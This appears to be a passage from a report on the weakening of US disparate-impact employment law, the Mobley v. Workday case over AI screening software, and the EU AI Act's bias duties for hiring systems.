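In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the department accepts unequal effects as evidence of intentional discrimination but not as a sufficient basis for liability. The department also argues that the EEOC's approach may push employers to consider race to avoid claims.

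The government's personnel office, OPM, then removed the Guidelines from the federal hiring rules. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, and the change has little direct effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Guidelines, but the National Law Review points out that its agenda is "not a change in existing law". By late October 2026, a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidance on disparate impact had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

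Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and neither an executive order nor a legal opinion can repeal it, so applicants can still sue. Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but courts already rely more on significance tests. Those tests would still be useful under the Justice Department's view, because statistics can be evidence of intent, as they were in both 1977 cases.

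The government has gone further under Title VI of the same act, which covers organizations that receive federal funds. The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists final rules from several departments, including Transportation, Agriculture and Labor, that limit their Title VI regulations to intentional discrimination.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, opposes these changes. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that screening software can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and that existing civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable. Intent may be very hard to prove when such software makes the decision. Burrows also says the law's main question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. That partly answers the Justice Department's objection,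 since an employer with a valid test can defend an unequal result, but employers still have an incentive to adjust the numbers to avoid a lawsuit.

The main court case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability, after failing to get more than 100 jobs at companies that used its products. According to the trade outlet HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, the judge ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. That ruling is not a finding that the software discriminates. By mid-2026, more plaintiffs had joined the case, and the judge was considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law.

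The four-fifths rule would be of limited use in that case because the Guidelines don't apply to federal age and disability discrimination laws. The parties may also dispute whether to pool applicants across Workday's clients or test each job separately. Pooling could hide disparities in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data, but separate tests would leave many samples too small to distinguish real disparities from noise.

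The European Union's AI Act classes systems for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk, which places duties on their providers whether or not anyone sues. Providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also represent the people on whom the system will be used. In some circumstances, providers may process sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and reduce bias, which could help with the missing data that limited the pymetrics study.

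Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the start date for the duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems, so a provider's current obligations depend on that amendment. The Act sets no limit on the size of a gap and prescribes no significance test. Unless technical standards or regulators specify these, the provider chooses the measure, the sample and the tolerance, which creates many opportunities for d-hacking.
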